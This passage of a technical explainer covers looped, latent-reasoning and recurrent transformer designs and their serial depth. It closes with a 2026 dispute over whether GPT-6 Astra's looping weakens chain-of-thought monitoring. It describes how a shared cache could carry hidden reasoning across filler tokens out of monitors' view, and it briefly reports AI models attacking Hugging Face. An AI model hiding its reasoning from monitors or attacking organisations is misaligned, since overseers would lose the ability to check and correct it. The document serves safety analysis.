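A better behavioural test would use updates that are difficult to merge, such as repeatedly squaring a number and adding 1, but the numbers would soon become very large. Keeping only the remainder after dividing by a small number would prevent this but make the updates easy to merge. With a large divisor, the model would have to multiply long numbers at every step, so a failure could mean either that it ran out of sequential steps or that it couldn't do the multiplication.

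## Architectures that loop layers or carry a state forward

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, and a layer's access to earlier tokens is limited to what the layers below it computed. Most of the limits described so far come from these two restrictions, and a new architecture can relax either one. It can run the same layers several times, which gives every token more depth. It can also carry a state forward by letting lower layers at later tokens use what higher layers computed for earlier tokens.

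Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent designs by whether the recurrence runs over depth, over tokens or over both, and by how many tokens the model takes in per recurrence step. Some of their examples are:

| Recurrence runs over | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformers | None found | None found |
| Tokens | Block-recurrent transformers | Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
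| Both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback memory (Fan and colleagues) | Coconut |

Looped transformers are in the first column because each pass processes the whole text at once. Mozer and colleagues stress that recurrence is necessary for full state tracking but doesn't guarantee it. A model that can process an entire training text in parallel is limited in how it can update a state.

### Running the same layers again

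The idea of looping goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies a single layer repeatedly. Newer designs usually repeat a block of several layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a well-known example called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. The first two layers (P) process the text, the next four (R) form the repeated block, and the last two (C) produce the prediction:

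$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and r is the number of passes. The block receives e on every pass, so it always has access to the input. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Looping can let a transformer answer multi-hop questions without storing duplicate facts. Suppose an MLP in the repeated block stores both the singer of "Superstition" and the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. The first pass can retrieve Stevie Wonder. On the second pass, the same MLP receives a vector that represents him, so it can retrieve his mother's name, Lula. A third pass could retrieve her birthplace. Looping may also help with the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected between facts as outputs and facts as inputs, because the block's output on one pass is its input on the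 next.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes experiments that tested memory and reasoning separately. Looping barely changed how much information the models stored but improved their performance on multi-step maths problems.

Looping also doesn't let a model carry a state forward indefinitely. On its fifth pass, the block reads earlier tokens as they were at the same point in their own fifth pass, so if a state depends on its previous value, each change must still be computed at a higher level than the last. With 132 levels and one change per level, Huginn could reach the hundredth change to b but not the two-hundredth.

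### What Huginn's extra passes do

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of passes randomly, with an average of about 32, which prepared the model to run with different amounts of computation. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

The first two attempts to train the looped model failed. In the first, the repeated block made the vectors at all tokens nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

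The final model did improve with more passes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved almost none with one pass and 35 to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, it came close to its best score with eight passes. The number of useful passes also grew with the amount of text in the prompt. On a set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 or more.

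The model wrote out its working on the maths problems, so the result doesn't measure reasoning without written steps. The extra passes may have improved each written step rather than replacing any. After training on 180 billion tokens each, the looped model scored 9 to 10% on GSM8K and a version that used the block only once scored about 2%. This comparison also has limited value, because the looped model used far more computation per token. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer.

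The evidence that each pass carries out one step of reasoning is weak. Geiping and colleagues let the model stop looping once its prediction for the next token had nearly stopped changing. On average, it took 3.5 more passes on moral scenarios than on high-school maths. The number of passes therefore seems to reflect how quickly the prediction settles, which needn't match the number of steps in a solution. They also saw the state move in orbits during numerical problems, but the orbits don't show which results the model was computing.

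Lu and colleagues (2025) tracked intermediate and final answers to arithmetic problems across Huginn's passes and found only limited evidence of a readable step-by-step process. Other researchers have decoded words from the state after each pass, which is easier in a model that has learned to produce an answer after different numbers of passes. In an informal test of Ouro-2.6B, which loops four times, the output was the same after every pass for more than 95% of tokens. Developers could use such readouts to find the tokens where extra passes changed the output, but not to explain why it changed.

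### Why recent models loop only a few times

Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model released in July 2026, runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found that more than two passes added little and made training slower and less stable. Training the looped design from scratch also worked better than converting an ordinary pretrained model.

With two passes, the model does about as much computation per token as one with 44 distinct layers. It saves memory by storing only 22 sets of layer weights, but its KV cache is as large as the 44-layer model's because each layer produces different keys and values on each pass.

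A fair test of looping therefore has to control for computation as well as parameters. Raschka describes one such test, *SMELT* (2026), which ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the vectors narrower to offset the extra computation. It also added parameters elsewhere, so the looped and ordinary models matched in total size, computation per token and cache size. *SMELT* estimates from fitted curves that looping reaches the same prediction error with about 7 to 18% less training computation. This reduction is useful, but it comes from only two passes, so it is weak evidence on whether a large model would benefit from dozens.

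### Thoughts that stay as vectors

Coconut, one of the designs in the bottom row of the table, replaces the words in a chain of thought with vectors. After reading a question, the model feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input, in place of a token, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing the answer. Each of these continuous thoughts adds serial depth because it sends a result back to the first layer, as a written token does. It can also carry much more information than a token, which holds about 17 bits.

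*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI. Coconut starts from a model that writes out its steps, and training gradually replaces each written step with a continuous thought. CODI trains with written steps and continuous thoughts side by side, and pushes the model's internal state at a key token to match across the two. The paper applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with six continuous thoughts per question.

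On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thoughts short, even to none at all. Models with written reasoning, by contrast, needed between 47 and 98% of their steps before their answers settled. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by using its thoughts to search many paths in parallel, but such a search can't be necessary if the model gets the same answers without the thoughts.

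Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, after continuous thoughts, or after written steps, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts gave almost no advantage over answering immediately. The gains reported earlier probably came from training on worked solutions.

On school maths problems, by contrast, the models did use their thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode them by applying a version of the logit lens to each thought and keeping the ten closest matches. One problem was to work out how long Carmen spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The matches included 30 (10 × 3) at one thought, 40 (5 × 8) at a later one and 70 (30 + 40) at another.

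They found a complete correct solution of this kind in 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems, and in 24 to 36% of the others. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so chance matches can't explain the difference. For these figures, the search could take the numbers being added or multiplied from the question. When it couldn't, the rate fell to between 8 and 17% for three of the four models, because their thoughts mostly contained results.

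A second method didn't require knowing the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation had produced a decoded number, changed one of that calculation's inputs in the question, and checked whether the decoded number changed as expected. For Coconut with GPT-2, this method assembled a full solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three.

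This shows that the decoded numbers depend on the right parts of the question, which is stronger evidence than decoding alone. It doesn't show that later thoughts use those numbers. Testing that would require changing a number inside a thought and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. The models had also learned from written solutions, so their thoughts were more likely to resemble ordinary steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining may be harder to interpret.

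### Carrying a state from one token to the next

Continuous thoughts add extra steps between tokens. Other designs send information from the upper layers of one token to the lower layers of the next while the model processes ordinary text. In principle, this lets a state stay at the same depth however long the text is. Training is difficult because exact recurrence requires processing the tokens in order.

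Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, change only where each layer's stored keys and values come from. If x is the vector entering a layer at token i and z is the vector leaving it, then, leaving out normalisation:

$$\text{ordinary: } k_i = Kx_i,\ v_i = Vx_i \qquad\qquad \text{recurrent: } k_i = Kz_i,\ v_i = Vz_i$$

A layer can therefore read its own output at earlier tokens. Layer 3 could compute b = 7 at one line, then read the 7 back at the next line and compute 14, without the state moving up a layer. The layer still keeps separate keys and values for every token, so it doesn't have to compress the whole text into one vector.

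During training, each layer now has to process the tokens one at a time. But its queries depend only on the vectors entering the layer, so it can compute all of them in advance. Once the keys and values for tokens 1 to 4 are ready, the software can add their contributions to tokens 5 to 8 in one step. For a text of N tokens, this reduces the data moved to and from main memory from about N² to about N log N, without changing the result. The MLPs still have to run token by token, so Oncescu and colleagues processed 512 texts in parallel to keep the hardware busy. The feedback memory of Fan and colleagues can't use this method, because its queries depend on what the top layers produced at earlier tokens.

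Among models with 300 million parameters, a six-layer recurrent transformer had a prediction error of 2.860, compared with 2.917 for an ordinary six-layer transformer and 2.892 for an ordinary 24-layer one. The recurrent layers therefore seemed to replace some of the depth. However, the models' training times may have differed, and accuracy on most of the question-answering tests was too close to guessing to be informative.

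In *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the model adds the previous token's vector from an upper-middle layer to the input of every layer at the current token. A second connection mixes that vector into the keys and values. In a 20-layer model, layer 12 was a better source than the last layer, perhaps because the last layer's vector is too specialised in choosing the next word.

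Training uses an approximation to avoid processing tokens one at a time. The model first processes the whole text in parallel and saves the vectors. It then recomputes every odd-numbered token using the saved vectors, and finally every even-numbered token using the updated ones. This trains the model to use the recurrent connection at every token, but never through a long chain of tokens. It takes about twice the usual computation.

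The table compares 20-layer models trained on the same amount of text. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better:

| Model | Full passes per generated token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 0.767 |
| Looped, two passes | 2 | 0.753 |
| Looped, three passes | 3 | 0.749 |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 1 | 0.752 |
| The same, with three recomputations in training | 1 | 0.749 |

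The recurrent models match the looped ones and generate text with only about 9% more delay than an ordinary transformer. However, the ordinary model in the table used less training computation. With equal training computation, a 24-layer model improved much less, from 0.699 to 0.695.

One of Huang and colleagues' own checks suggests that the model makes little use of long recurrent chains. They processed a prompt of 1,024 tokens either strictly in order or in a single parallel pass, then measured how well the model predicted the next 1,024 tokens. The results differed by less than 0.001 bits per byte. If the model had been building up an important state across the prompt, the parallel pass should have made its predictions noticeably worse. However, this result is an average over ordinary text, so such a state could still matter for a few tokens.

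A third design from 2026, T2MLR, feeds a middle-layer vector from the previous token into an earlier layer at the current one. It did better than ordinary transformers with the same data and number of parameters, both in general pretraining and after training on multi-hop questions. Recurrence over a small group of middle layers, as little as 20% of the network, often worked better than recurrence over all of them. Adding the connection to a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, followed by brief further training, substantially improved the model's maths. Recurrence slows training less when it is added this late, because most of the training can stay parallel. Mozer and colleagues similarly recommend starting with ordinary pretraining and adding recurrence later.

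All three designs allow token-by-token state updates, but better average predictions don't show that the models learned to perform them. Oncescu and colleagues say they don't claim that training leads to such updates. Long permutation or parity sequences would test this more directly.

### Linear state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba already carry a state from token to token within each layer. Many of them use an update that is linear in the old state:

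$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Two such updates combine into one update of the same form, so an associative scan can process a training text in parallel. This is fast, but Mozer and colleagues report that most of these models are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer.

The reason is easiest to see when A only rescales each number in the state separately. The combined effect of a thousand updates is then to multiply each number by a product of a thousand factors, which a network of fixed depth can compute directly from the text without applying the updates one after another.

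Many models also keep these factors between 0 and 1, which rules out even simple changes. To track parity in a single number, an update must turn some value u into v, and v back into u. If the update multiplies by a and adds c, then:

$$au + c = v, \quad av + c = u \quad \Rightarrow \quad a(u - v) = -(u - v) \quad \Rightarrow \quad a = -1$$

DeltaNet allows richer updates, because its matrix can mix the numbers in the state. In simplified form, with k a vector of length 1:

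$$A = I - \beta k k^\top$$

In the usual version, β lies between 0 and 1, and the update erases part of what the state holds in the direction k. Extending β to 2 lets the update reverse that direction instead. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, for example, A swaps two numbers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A series of swaps can produce any permutation, including the permutations of five objects that fixed-depth transformers probably can't compose in sequences of every length. DeltaProduct performs several updates per token, so one token can represent several swaps. Mozer and colleagues also list RWKV-7 and PaTH attention, which build on the same update rule, among the designs that go beyond ordinary transformers.

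These models can still train in parallel, because their matrices also merge in pairs. The merging takes more rounds as the text gets longer, so the depth isn't fixed. But the updates are linear, and a nonlinear rule such as replacing b with b² + 1 doesn't merge into a compact form. Following such a rule exactly for an unlimited number of steps requires a model that works through the steps in order.

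### How a shared cache can add depth

A looped transformer normally keeps separate keys and values for every pass, which takes a lot of memory. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory use by giving each token a fixed number of cache slots and letting later passes overwrite the entries from earlier ones. Overwriting entries this way can turn a model that loops only over depth into one that also carries a state between tokens.

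Suppose a model makes four passes and has two slots per token. Passes 1 and 3 use the first slot, and passes 2 and 4 use the second. Once the model has finished a token, its slots hold only the results of passes 3 and 4. The next token then reads them as follows:

| Pass at the current token | Separate caches: reads earlier tokens from | Two shared slots: reads earlier tokens from |
|---|---|---|
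| 1 | Pass 1 | Pass 3 |
| 2 | Pass 2 | Pass 4 |
| 3 | Pass 3 | Pass 3 |
| 4 | Pass 4 | Pass 4 |

With shared slots, the first pass at token 2 can use a result stored by the third pass at token 1. Token 2 can process that result further and store it in its own third pass, and the first pass at token 3 can then read it. Each token before the last adds two passes to the chain, and the last token can add all four. Over 100 generated tokens, the longest chain is 99 × 2 + 4 = 202 passes, compared with four if the caches were separate.

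A limit on passes per token therefore doesn't limit the opaque serial depth of a whole response. The result moves through the cache rather than the text, so the tokens in between could be anything, including filler. Letting a token read the deepest available cache entry for every earlier token has a similar effect. Geiping and colleagues do this when some tokens stop looping early. They also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of random noise, which saved one or two passes.

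This extra depth appears only when the model processes tokens one at a time. If the software processes a prompt in parallel, every token makes its first pass before any token reaches its third, so no deeper results exist yet for later tokens to read. The way the software runs the model can therefore change what the model computes, whereas an ordinary KV cache only avoids repeating work.

A model with this path might not use it. Geiping and colleagues added cache sharing to Huginn after training, so Huginn wasn't trained to pass results along this way. Chat quality didn't suffer with four slots, but they didn't test long chains of updates. According to Raschka, the developers of Nanbeige 4.2 also tried sharing a cache between its two passes, and the model performed worse.

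### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue in early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information, a technology news site, reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Safety researchers were concerned that a model that does more of its reasoning internally might leave less written reasoning to check. AI companies rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read that written reasoning to look for dangerous plans.

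Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Raschka quotes him as saying that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

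Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, treats it as established that Astra loops, and reports that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably loops but stresses that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

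Some of the criticism came before Pachocki's reply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

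Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, responded to Pachocki by arguing that even if OpenAI goes no further, other companies might, so the industry needs a technical standard for keeping reasoning readable. Several other experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Looping makes this concern more pressing because developers can increase the number of passes without adding weights. For example, Huginn could run with 64 passes after training with an average of about 32.

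A looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Huginn did on maths problems, so Kahn overstates the risk when he writes that such a model's only natural-language output is its final answer. The loops add computation before each written token, but there is no obvious reason why running 32 layers twice should be harder to monitor than running 64 layers once.

Raschka also doubts that looping explains much of Astra's performance, and gives more credit to better training and data. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly when the written reasoning is shorter and less informative. As Raschka points out, this doesn't show that looping is the cause, since more capable models often need fewer written steps.

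If Pachocki's figure refers to the depth of one forward pass, it rules out a model that loops hundreds of times before each token. But he didn't say whether he was counting depth per token or over a whole response, and the shared-cache example shows that the two can differ greatly. OpenAI hasn't described how Astra's cache works, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares it across passes. OpenAI also hasn't said how many passes Astra makes, if it loops at all, which layers it repeats, or whether it trained with more passes than it now uses. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later.
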